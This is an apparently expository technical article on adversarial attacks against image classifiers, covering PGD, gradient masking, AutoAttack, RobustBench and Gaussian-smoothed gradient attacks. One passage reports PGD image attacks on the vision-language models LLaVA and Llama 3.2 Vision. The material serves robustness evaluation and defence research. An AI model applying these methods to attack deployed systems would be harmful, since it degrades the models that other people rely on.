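Mądry and colleagues also released a network of each kind, apparently from separate training runs, and invited others to attack the digit network in *mnist challenge* (2017). PGD with 100 steps reduced that network's accuracy to 92.52% from one start and 89.62% from 50. The best submission, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. The network's accuracy on clean images was 98.53%, so one-start PGD had found about 57% as many adversarial examples as the best submission, and 50-start PGD had found 85% as many. PGD originally reduced the released CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 47.04%. In 2020, Croce and Hein's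 AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, reduced it to 44.04%, so PGD had found about 93% as many adversarial examples as the ensemble.

These comparisons use the best known attack as the reference, but that attack may also miss some adversarial perturbations. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests has a better reference, because it was trained so that its robustness could be proved. Its true robust accuracy is at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so AutoAttack overestimated it by at most 0.64 percentage points. An improved PGD attack with cross-entropy loss measured 95.32%, which is between 1.4 and 2.0 points too high.

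Projected gradient descent probably misses some adversarial examples because it moves towards the wrong class. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, 2020) describes an image whose first gradient leads towards one class, while the only adversarial examples within the budget belong to another. Random starts vary the initial direction somewhat. Targeting each incorrect class in turn varies it more, but requires one run per class.

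Croce and Hein's results support this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with feature scattering, an untargeted attack with five restarts reduced accuracy to 48.96%, while runs targeted at each of the nine wrong classes reduced it to 37.29%. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, switching to targeted runs changed accuracy by only 1.75 points. Both attacks use gradients, so the success of a single untargeted search depends heavily on how the defender trained the network.

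Sriramanan and colleagues wanted the benefit of targeted attacks without running one for every class. Their attack adds a term to the loss that increases as the network's output probabilities change, with extra weight on the classes whose probabilities have already moved most. The attack gradually reduces this term to zero, so the final steps maximise the original loss.

### A case where restarts cannot help

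PGD failed more seriously when Mądry and colleagues attacked their digit network under an l_2 budget. It could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a perturbation large enough to change which digit a person would see. They concluded that PGD was overestimating the network's robustness, and an attack that does not use gradients confirmed this.

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh trained similar networks and measured the gap at ε = 2 by comparing PGD, run with 100 steps and 40 restarts, with the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The last column counts an image as robust only if it survives every l_2 attack they ran.

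| MNIST network | l_2 PGD | Boundary Attack | All l_2 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% |
| Trained on l_∞ PGD | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% |
| Trained on l_2 PGD | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained on l_1, l_2 and l_∞ attacks | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% |

The Boundary Attack is normally weaker than PGD, as the first and third rows show. But on the l_∞-trained network, it succeeded on most of the images where PGD failed.

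Tramèr and Boneh traced the cause to the network's first layer, which had learned to compute functions such as $\max(0, x_i - 0.3)$ for each pixel value $x_i$. Most MNIST pixels are black, with a value of 0. An l_∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise them above the threshold, so these functions block the attack the network was trained against. An l_2 attacker with a budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, well above the threshold. But the functions have zero slope at 0, so the gradient gives almost no information about which 16 pixels to choose.

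More restarts hardly change this. A random l_2 perturbation of length 2 spread over 784 pixels typically changes each one by about 0.07, so nearly every start leaves the black pixels below 0.3, where the loss is flat. Forty runs can agree closely because they all lack the same gradient information. Agreement between restarts is therefore weak evidence that PGD has found the worst case.

The Boundary Attack doesn't refute the conjecture, because it isn't a first-order attack. But Mądry and colleagues had also expected robustness to PGD to carry over to "a wide range of attacks that encompasses all current approaches", and it did not carry over to the Boundary Attack under l_2.

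In the table, the l_∞-trained network does better against l_2 PGD than the network trained on l_2 PGD, although its real l_2 robustness is far worse. Perfectly minimising the l_2 PGD loss would therefore have favoured the l_∞-trained network over the more robust one that l_2 training actually produced. Training on all three norms did produce some masking, as the last row shows.

Tramèr and Boneh did not see the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Their gradient-based l_1 attack reduced an l_∞-trained network's accuracy to 19.4%, while a gradient-free attack reduced it only to 52.7%. MNIST pixels are nearly black or white, which makes thresholding unusually effective, so the l_2 failure may not be typical of richer images.

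### How defences break the gradient

The digit network learned to mask its gradients during training. Other defences mask gradients because of how they are built, whether or not their makers intend it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this obfuscation and distinguish three forms.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a list of zeros and ones that records which levels it exceeds. With ten levels, a value of 0.57 exceeds the levels from 0.1 to 0.5, so the first five entries are ones. A tiny change to the value doesn't alter the list, so the derivative is zero. But an increase of 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, takes the value past 0.6 and changes the sixth entry to a one.

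Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence when it computes the prediction, then substitutes a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. If a defence cleans up an image without changing it much, the substitute can be a function that returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. Using the substitute for the prediction as well worked much worse or failed altogether.

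**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that randomise the input or the network. Each run uses a new random draw, so its gradient may point in a different direction from the last. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT).

**Vanishing or exploding gradients** often come from defences that pass the input through a long loop before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass through the loop. Over a hundred passes, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and a factor of 1.2 enlarges it about 80 million times. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged.

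Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh to 55%. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l_∞ attacks. This result doesn't conflict with the l_2 failure on MNIST, which involves a different dataset and norm.

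Gradients can also disappear through rounding alone. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy as

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x Z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x Z_i$$

When the network is very confident, $p_y$ is close to 1, every other $p_i$ is close to 0, and the whole expression shrinks. With two classes and a margin of 110, the wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store a number that small, so the computed gradient is exactly zero.

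Multiplying all the logits by 100 can make the gradient vanish without changing any predictions. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective.

### Can an evaluator tell that an attack is failing?

Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a one-step attack beats an iterative one, when an attack without access to the model beats one with full access, or when random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Success should also rise with the perturbation budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image entirely.

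This last check takes little effort and still catches problems. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) includes attacks with a budget of 255/255 on a small network for reading ballots. Accuracy should have been zero, but a version of PGD with momentum left it at 16%. Every iterative attack that used cross-entropy had trouble with this network. On one version of the data, FGSM reduced accuracy to zero but the iterative attacks did not, which is a second warning sign.

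One can also examine the path that PGD takes. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Dhairysheel Durgule recorded 20-step attacks on 3,000 correctly classified images from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. He compared an ordinary network with two adversarially trained ones, whose training budgets were 0.1 and 0.2. Under attacks with a budget of 0.2, the two robust networks scored 8.35% and 68.24%, but their average loss curves looked alike and ended only 0.052 apart. Durgule concluded that loss curves are a poor guide to robustness and that the number of steps before the first misclassification is a better one.

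The comparison is weaker than it appears because he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have similar robust accuracy (72.98% and 75.26%), so we should expect similar curves. The number of steps to failure also tracks robustness almost by definition, since a single PGD run counts an image as robust if it survives all 20 steps.

Durgule also describes the alignment of successive gradients as similar in the two robust networks, but the average cosine similarity he measured at the first step was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 was more robust at the larger budget, despite its less stable gradients. Smooth progress therefore doesn't indicate that a network is robust, and erratic gradients don't necessarily mean that the attack is missing a network's weaknesses.

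### Auto-PGD and AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that works without tuning for each defence. Its core is Auto-PGD, the version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The checks for progress become more frequent during a run, so the search spends longest exploring the ball with large steps before smaller ones refine the best point found. If it halves the step at all eight checks in a run of 100 iterations, the step ends at ε/128. Each update combines three quarters of the newly proposed move with one quarter of the previous one:

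$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z_{k+1} - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big)$$

Here $z_{k+1}$ is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach.

Auto-PGD's step-size schedule depends on the total number of iterations, so a longer run explores for longer. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with fixed-step PGD on four adversarially trained networks, trying fixed step sizes from 2ε down to ε/100. After 1,000 iterations, PGD had levelled off at a lower loss than Auto-PGD reached, whichever fixed step size it used, so an attack that runs for many iterations is not necessarily strong.

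The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule. Croce and Hein introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits and reverses the sign:

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \ne y} Z_i}{Z_{\pi_1} - Z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 2, 1 and −1, with the first class correct, the DLR is −1/3. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −1/3, so scaling cannot make its gradient vanish in the same way. Across 43 networks, switching Auto-PGD from cross-entropy to DLR lowered average robust accuracy from 54.00% to 48.53%. The step rule had gained only 0.84 points over the best fixed step size.

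AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest successful perturbation, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

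No one of these is reliable on its own, as the robust accuracies below show.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, neural level sets | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
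| CIFAR-10, Jacobian regularisation | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. On the defence in the third row, whose gradients had rounded to zero, the cross-entropy attack overstates robust accuracy by about 39 percentage points. On the last network, which has a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB finds no adversarial examples. Random search does better on that network than any gradient attack.

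Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original evaluation for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, the two accuracies differed by only 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used a version of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

### Evaluation in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which proposes a new defence, calls it the most widely trusted benchmark for robustness. Some evaluators now check for gradient masking first. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, does this using a threshold of 0.15 for the discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks. Auto-ART also tests several norms, since a network can do well in one and badly in another.

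The main public ranking is RobustBench, which runs AutoAttack on submitted networks and also records a lower accuracy if a stronger attack achieves one. On CIFAR-10, at an l_∞ budget of 8/255, the top network has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. It dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The network from Mądry and colleagues ranks 79th, with a robust accuracy of 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top network's robust accuracy is 42.66%.

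Making a network robust still lowers its accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and finds that the robust ones make substantially more errors on these images.

The second-ranked CIFAR-10 network would rank first on AutoAttack alone, with 75.28% robust accuracy. It adds an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations inside an already robust network. When evaluators ran Auto-PGD with BPDA to get useful gradients through MeanSparse, the network's robust accuracy fell to 73.10%.

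Accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best known attack differs by more than 0.2 points for only five of the 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 ranking. Two use MeanSparse and one mixes the outputs of several networks. Another contains a neural differential equation, and its accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when evaluators transferred adversarial examples from the network it was built on. The fifth is the k-winners-take-all network from the last row of the table, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one more of Auto-PGD. For conventional adversarially trained networks, the largest difference is 0.13 points, though part of that agreement may be due to a lack of further attempts to break them.

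For models that produce text, evaluators have no equally established test and often use PGD alone. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos used PGD to attack the images given to LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and scored the models' answers on part of VQA v2, a standard set of questions about images. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it under attack, particularly at larger budgets. Llama may be more robust, or PGD may only have been worse at increasing Llama's loss.

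## Why does averaging gradients over Gaussian noise smooth the loss?

PGD bases each step on the gradient at a single point. If the loss has small ripples on top of a broader upward slope, that gradient may reflect only a ripple and lead away from higher loss. Averaging gradients over the surrounding region cancels much of the ripple and leaves the broader slope. Smoothed PGD does this by adding Gaussian noise to the current image several times, computing the gradient at each noisy copy, and stepping in the direction of the average.

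### The smoothed loss

Write L(x) for the loss at an input x, with the network and the true class held fixed. The smoothed loss is the expected loss after adding noise:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(x+\eta)\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here η is a vector of independent Gaussian draws, one for each pixel value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It is separate from δ, the perturbation that the attacker chooses. Writing the expectation as an integral over all points u gives

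$$L_\sigma(x) = \int L(u)\, k_\sigma(x-u)\, du, \qquad k_\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{(2\pi\sigma^2)^{d/2}}\, e^{-\|z\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)}$$

where d is the number of pixel values. This is a weighted average of the loss everywhere, with the largest weights near x. Mathematicians call the operation a convolution with a Gaussian. Photo editors apply the same operation to pictures as a Gaussian blur, but here it blurs the loss, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a function of 3,072 variables.

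*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) uses an older name for Gaussian smoothing, the Weierstrass transform. The textbook version applies to functions of one variable and fixes the Gaussian's variance at 2 (the paper gives the variance as √2, which is the standard deviation). The paper extends the transform to many variables and lets the attacker choose σ.

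Starnes, Dereventsov and Webster (2023) point out in *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* that smoothed functions satisfy the heat equation. If L were a temperature, $L_\sigma$ would be the temperature after heat had spread for a time proportional to σ². This spreading lowers the peaks, raises the valleys, and smooths out fine detail fastest.

Nobody can compute the integral directly for an image, because even a grid with only two points per pixel value would need 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, evaluations of the network. An attack therefore estimates the integral from random samples.

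### Why the average gradient is the right one

To climb $L_\sigma$, the attack needs its gradient. Suppose one pixel value changes by a small amount h, and let e be the vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere. The smoothed loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{L_\sigma(x+he) - L_\sigma(x)}{h} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L(x+he+\eta) - L(x+\eta)}{h}\right]$$

As h shrinks to zero, the fraction on the right becomes the slope of the original loss at the noisy copy x + η. Doing this for every pixel value gives

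$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla L(x+\eta)\big]$$

so the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients.

This argument moves a limit inside an expectation. That is valid if L is Lipschitz, meaning that the loss never changes by more than some constant K times the distance moved, because the fraction then stays between −K and K. Cross-entropy on a network built from linear layers and the function max(0, z) is Lipschitz. It has kinks where no gradient exists, but the chance that Gaussian noise lands exactly on one is zero. A loss with jumps is not Lipschitz, and its averaged gradients can be badly wrong because they miss the jumps.

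*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves the identity for convex Lipschitz functions. It also shows that the smoothed gradient changes by at most K/σ per unit of distance, whereas the original gradient can change abruptly at a kink. Doubling σ halves this limit, so a step of a given length is less likely to overshoot.

### The algorithm

Smoothed PGD differs from PGD in one line, marked below. As before, s(g) is the step direction for the chosen norm, α is the step size, and Π projects onto the allowed set.

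```
δ ← a random allowed perturbation
repeat T times:
    draw η_1, ..., η_m from N(0, σ²I) and set
    g ← (1/m) Σ ∇L(x + δ + η_i)        ← PGD uses g ← ∇L(x + δ)
    δ ← Π(δ + α s(g))
    if the model misclassifies x + δ, return x + δ
report failure
```

Setting σ to zero turns this back into PGD. The noise only affects the direction of the step, and the attack never adds it to the returned image. The noisy copies can therefore lie outside the budget or the range of valid pixel values. Clipping them would change the distribution of the noise, so the average would no longer estimate the gradient of a Gaussian-smoothed loss.

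The attack must average the gradients before taking the sign. Suppose three noisy copies give gradients of −1, −1 and 5 for one pixel. Their average is 1, so the pixel should become brighter. Taking the signs first would make it darker, because two of the three are negative.

Each step now requires m gradients instead of one. With m = 16, a 100-step attack computes 1,600 gradients per image, as many as 16 ordinary PGD runs of the same length from different random starts. A fair comparison has to account for this extra computation.

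### A loss with a ripple

A loss with one variable shows what the averaging removes. Take

$$L(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$$

The first term has a constant slope of 1. The second adds a ripple with an amplitude of only 0.1, but its peaks are 0.126 apart, so it dominates the total slope, which is 1 + 5cos(50x). The total slope ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative at about 44% of points. At those points, PGD steps left, although the loss rises to the right over longer distances.

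To smooth the ripple, expand the sine of a sum:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sin(\omega(x+\eta))\big] = \sin(\omega x)\,\mathbb{E}[\cos(\omega\eta)] + \cos(\omega x)\,\mathbb{E}[\sin(\omega\eta)]$$

Positive and negative noise are equally likely, so the last expectation is zero. The expectation of cos(ωη) is $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$, a standard result for Gaussian noise. The straight part of the loss doesn't change, because the noise averages to zero. The smoothed loss is therefore

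$$L_\sigma(x) = x + 0.1\, e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}\sin(\omega x), \qquad \omega = 50$$

The ripple keeps its position and spacing but loses height. How much it loses depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Share of the ripple left | Range of slopes | Points with a negative slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −4 to 6 | 44% |
| 0.01 | 88% | −3.41 to 5.41 | 43% |
| 0.02 | 61% | −2.03 to 4.03 | 39% |
| 0.03 | 32% | −0.62 to 2.62 | 29% |
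| 0.04 | 14% | 0.32 to 1.68 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 0.78 to 1.22 | 0% |

At σ = 0.01, nearly all the noisy copies fall on the same side of the same ripple, so their gradients point the search in the same wrong direction. The negative slopes disappear once σ exceeds about 0.036, a little over a quarter of the distance between peaks.

Suppose the attack starts at x = 0, takes steps of 0.05, and must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The slope at the start is 6, so PGD moves to 0.05, where the slope is −3, and moves back to 0. It alternates between these two points forever, and the loss never exceeds 0.11. With σ = 0.05 and enough noisy copies for an accurate average, every averaged slope is positive, so the search moves right at each step. After ten steps it reaches 0.5, where the loss is 0.487.

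The loss can ripple in any direction in image space. If the loss contains a term such as sin(w · x), where w is a vector, smoothing multiplies that term by $e^{-\sigma^2\|w\|_2^2/2}$, so fast ripples shrink much more than slow ones. At σ = 0.05, a ripple half as fast as the one in the example keeps 46% of its height, while one twice as fast keeps less than 0.001%.

### What a larger σ costs

The formula applies to every feature of the loss, including those that matter to the attack. With σ = 0.5, a hill ten times as wide as the ripple would also lose 96% of its height, and the adversarial examples might be on that hill.

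For a small σ and a loss with enough derivatives, the change is approximately

$$L_\sigma(x) \approx L(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The sum measures the total curvature at x. It is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so smoothing lowers peaks and raises valleys. If the curvature is the same everywhere, the added term is constant and the gradient doesn't change. Otherwise the smoothed gradient is biased, meaning it differs systematically from the gradient of the original loss. Drawing more noisy copies doesn't remove the bias, because the average converges to the gradient of $L_\sigma$, not of L.

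With thousands of pixels, the two functions can differ a lot. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* bounds the gap between them by Kσ√d, which is 2.77K for a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.05. An l_∞ budget of 8/255 allows perturbations with an l_2 norm of at most 1.74, so the attack can change the loss by at most 1.74K. In the worst case, smoothing could therefore change the loss by more than the attack can. The gap may be much smaller for real losses, but the bound doesn't guarantee this.

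A peak of the smoothed loss can even sit in a valley of the original. Starnes and colleagues illustrate smoothing with a function to be minimised, and turning it upside down gives a loss for an attack to climb:

$$L(x) = 2x^2 - x^4 - \cos(2\pi x)$$

This loss has two equal peaks of 1.47, at about x = −0.54 and x = 0.54. Between them, at x = 0, it falls to −1, its lowest value between −1.5 and 1.5. When the noise has a standard deviation above about 0.58, smoothing merges the two peaks into one at x = 0, so an attack that climbed the smoothed loss perfectly would end at this low point of the original loss.

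Gradually reducing σ can avoid this. As σ falls below 0.58, the merged peak splits in two, and following either branch while σ shrinks to zero leads to one of the original peaks. A search exactly at x = 0 needs a small perturbation to leave it. Optimisation researchers call this approach a continuation method. *Training Recurrent Neural Networks by Diffusion* (2016) applies it to training networks, starting with a large σ and following the best solution as σ shrinks. Starnes and colleagues note that a continuous path of solutions may not exist, so the method is not guaranteed to succeed.

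*Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) points to another limitation of smoothing. It averages neighbouring gradients uniformly, so a noisy copy far below any promising peak counts as much as one near the top. The paper proposes smoothing a probability distribution built from the objective instead of the objective itself.

Because of the bias, the attack must check its result on the original model, without noise. In the ripple example, suppose the model makes a mistake whenever the loss exceeds 0.49. At x = 0.5, where the smoothed search ends, the smoothed loss is 0.499, which is above this threshold, but the original loss is 0.487, so the model still classifies the input correctly. The highest original loss in the allowed range is 0.510, at x = 0.412. The search had already passed an adversarial example at x = 0.4, where the original loss is 0.491, and the algorithm above would have caught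 it because it checks the model's prediction after every step.

The bias matters only if the attacker wants to raise the original loss. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026), which attacks networks that decode transmitted signals, uses a smoothed loss as its objective and estimates the gradient with the same average over Gaussian samples. That average is an unbiased estimate of the smoothed loss's gradient.

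### From saliency maps to attacks

Optimisation researchers averaged gradients over random noise years before anyone used the idea in an attack. *On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (2015) estimates the smoothed gradient from a single point, shifted by random noise drawn from a ball rather than a Gaussian. *Approximating meta-heuristics with homotopic recurrent neural networks* (2017) already uses the name Weierstrass transform for smoothing a network's loss.

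The version of gradient averaging that attackers adopted came from work on explaining image classifiers. A saliency map shows how strongly each pixel influences the score of a class, and the simplest way to draw one is to plot the gradient of that score. These maps often look speckled, with apparently random pixels lit up. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that the gradient was fluctuating sharply over tiny distances. They moved gradually from an image to a noisy copy that looked identical. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient at the pixel they tracked changed substantially.

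To fix this, they averaged the maps of many noisy copies. Noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. They judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows what a correct map looks like, and they acknowledged that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), which traces a prediction back to regions of the training images, still uses the technique, averaging over about 50 copies with noise of 5% to 20%.

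In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) added SmoothGrad's averaging to an iterative signed-gradient attack to make adversarial examples transfer better between networks. They called this the variance-reduced attack. They hypothesized that two accurate networks have losses with similar large-scale shapes but different small-scale fluctuations, so following one network's fluctuations does little to help an attack on the other. They found that averaging the first network's gradient brought it closer in direction to the second network's gradient, and that the similarity grew with the number of noisy copies. This supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, since averaging might help for other reasons.

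Wu and colleagues also described an input with a high smoothed loss as one that the model tends to get wrong even after Gaussian noise is added. Such an input might also fool a different model. The best σ was about 15 for one ImageNet network and 20 for another, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. In most of their ImageNet tests, σ and the l_∞ budget were both 15. With those settings, the noise moves about a third of the pixel values in each copy farther than the budget allows, so much of the attack's information comes from outside the ball.

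Later transfer attacks also average gradients over a neighbourhood. One of them, variance tuning, computes the average gradient near the current image, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds this difference to the gradient used in the next update. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) evaluate the subtracted gradient and the update gradient at the same point, so the two cancel and leave the neighbourhood average combined with momentum. The samples come from a ball around the image rather than a Gaussian, but the smoothing works on the same principle.

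In 2022, Eustratiadis and colleagues used almost the same update as Wu and colleagues had in 2018, but for a white-box attack. They argued that some defences work largely by making the loss rough, which stops PGD from finding a reliable direction. Their attack, WT-PGD, adds a random start to the 2018 update and, for models whose output is random, a second average over the model's own randomness. They acknowledged that other researchers had already used Gaussian sampling against defences that obscure their gradients. They contributed the explanation of it as smoothing and a systematic test on six defences, all of which lost accuracy.

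They used 16 noisy copies and set σ to 0.05 for what they call "normalized images". If that means pixel values from 0 to 1, their σ is close to the 15/255, or 0.059, of Wu and colleagues. The attack weakened with a smaller σ, which left the ripples in place, and with a larger σ, which sampled images too different from the original to be informative. The best σ should depend on how widely spaced a model's ripples are, so 0.05 is a sensible starting point for a search but may be wrong for a new defence.

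### Other attacks described as smooth

Some attacks smooth the perturbation instead of the loss. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a network that diagnoses irregular heart rhythms from electrical recordings. Ordinary PGD gave the recordings square-edged steps that no heart would produce. To avoid these, they replaced each value of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours in time, using five Gaussian kernels between 5 and 19 time steps wide, while PGD updated the unblurred perturbation. The attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the recordings that the network had originally classified correctly. Two specialists could tell the altered recordings from the originals 62% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary PGD. This smoothing uses no random copies of the recording, and its σ measures time rather than the size of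 any noise.

Translation-invariant attacks smooth the gradient across neighbouring pixels. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues wanted perturbations that would still work if the image shifted slightly. Averaging over all shifts of up to ten pixels in each direction would require 441 gradients per step. They assumed that a small shift of the image leaves the gradient nearly unchanged, so they could compute one gradient and average shifted copies of it, which is equivalent to blurring it with a fixed kernel.

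If the loss is linear, smoothed PGD takes exactly the same steps as PGD, because the gradient is the same at every noisy copy of the input. But the electrocardiogram attack would still blur the perturbation, and the translation-invariant attack would still mix the gradients of neighbouring pixels. For example, if three pixels in a row have gradients of 2, −1 and 2, an equal-weight average gives the middle one a gradient of 1 and reverses its step.

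## How many random samples does a gradient estimate need?

Smoothed PGD estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss from m noisy copies of the input, so the estimate varies with the noise drawn. The required m depends on how much the gradient varies between copies relative to its average, and this ratio differs from pixel to pixel.

### How fast the error shrinks

Take a single pixel value and its gradient at m independent noisy copies. Each of the m numbers has mean μ, the slope of the smoothed loss for that pixel, and standard deviation τ. (The noise scale σ measures how far the copies are from the image, and τ measures how much their gradients differ.) Variances of independent numbers add, so the sum has variance mτ². Dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m²:

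$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g) = \frac{\tau^2}{m}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt m}$$

Four times as many copies halve the error, and a hundred times as many reduce it to a tenth.

In the ripple example from the previous section, with σ = 0.05, the slope at a noisy copy of x is 1 + 5cos(50(x + η)). Where the mean slope is 1, the slope at one copy has a standard deviation of about 3.5. The table gives the chance that the average slope over m copies has the correct, positive sign. The entry for m = 1 is exact, and the others use the normal approximation.

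| Copies (m) | Standard error | Chance of the correct sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.54 | 56% |
| 4 | 1.77 | 71% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 87% |
| 64 | 0.44 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.35 | 99.8% |

With 16 copies, the attack still moves the wrong way about one time in eight.

### What the noise does to a signed step

The averaged gradient is an unbiased estimate of μ, but its sign is a biased estimate of the sign of μ. Here the true sign is +1, while the sign computed from 16 copies averages 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74.

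Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, met the same bias when they trained networks using only the signs of noisy gradients. They proved that the chance of a wrong sign is at most the standard error divided by the size of the true gradient:

$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \le \frac{\tau}{\sqrt m\,|\mu|}$$

This holds for noise of any shape with a finite variance, so it is often loose. For 16 copies in the ripple example it gives 88%, when the real figure is about 13%. The normal approximation is more useful for choosing m. To get the sign right 95% of the time, the attack needs about

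$$m \approx 2.7\left(\frac{\tau}{\mu}\right)^2$$

copies, which is 34 for the ripple. A pixel with the same τ and a mean gradient of 0.1 would need about 3,400.

The estimated sign is therefore wrong most often for pixels with small mean gradients, but these pixels also affect the loss least. Suppose three pixels have mean gradients of 3, 1 and 0.1, each with τ = 3.5, and the attack averages 16 copies. It gets the signs right 99.97%, 87% and 54% of the time. A step with every sign correct would raise the linearised smoothed loss by 4.1 times the step size, and the noisy step raises it by 3.75 times the step size on average. The third pixel moves almost at random, but this reduces the gain very little.

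Small gradients are a bigger problem when no value has a large one. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image had a mean gradient of 0.1 and the same τ, each step would achieve only 9% of the best possible gain. The steps would still go uphill on average, so an attack could make up for the noise by taking more of them.

Skewed noise can make the expected step go downhill. The earlier pixel, with gradients of −1, −1 and 5, should become brighter. If noisy copies give these values in the same proportions, a search that uses one copy per step darkens the pixel two times out of three, and more steps take it further in the wrong direction on average. The average of three copies has the correct sign 70% of the time, and the average of ten about 90%. Bernstein and colleagues avoid this problem in their small-batch analysis by assuming that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. *Error Feedback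 Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019) constructs simple convex problems, with no false local solutions, on which sign-based methods still fail to converge.

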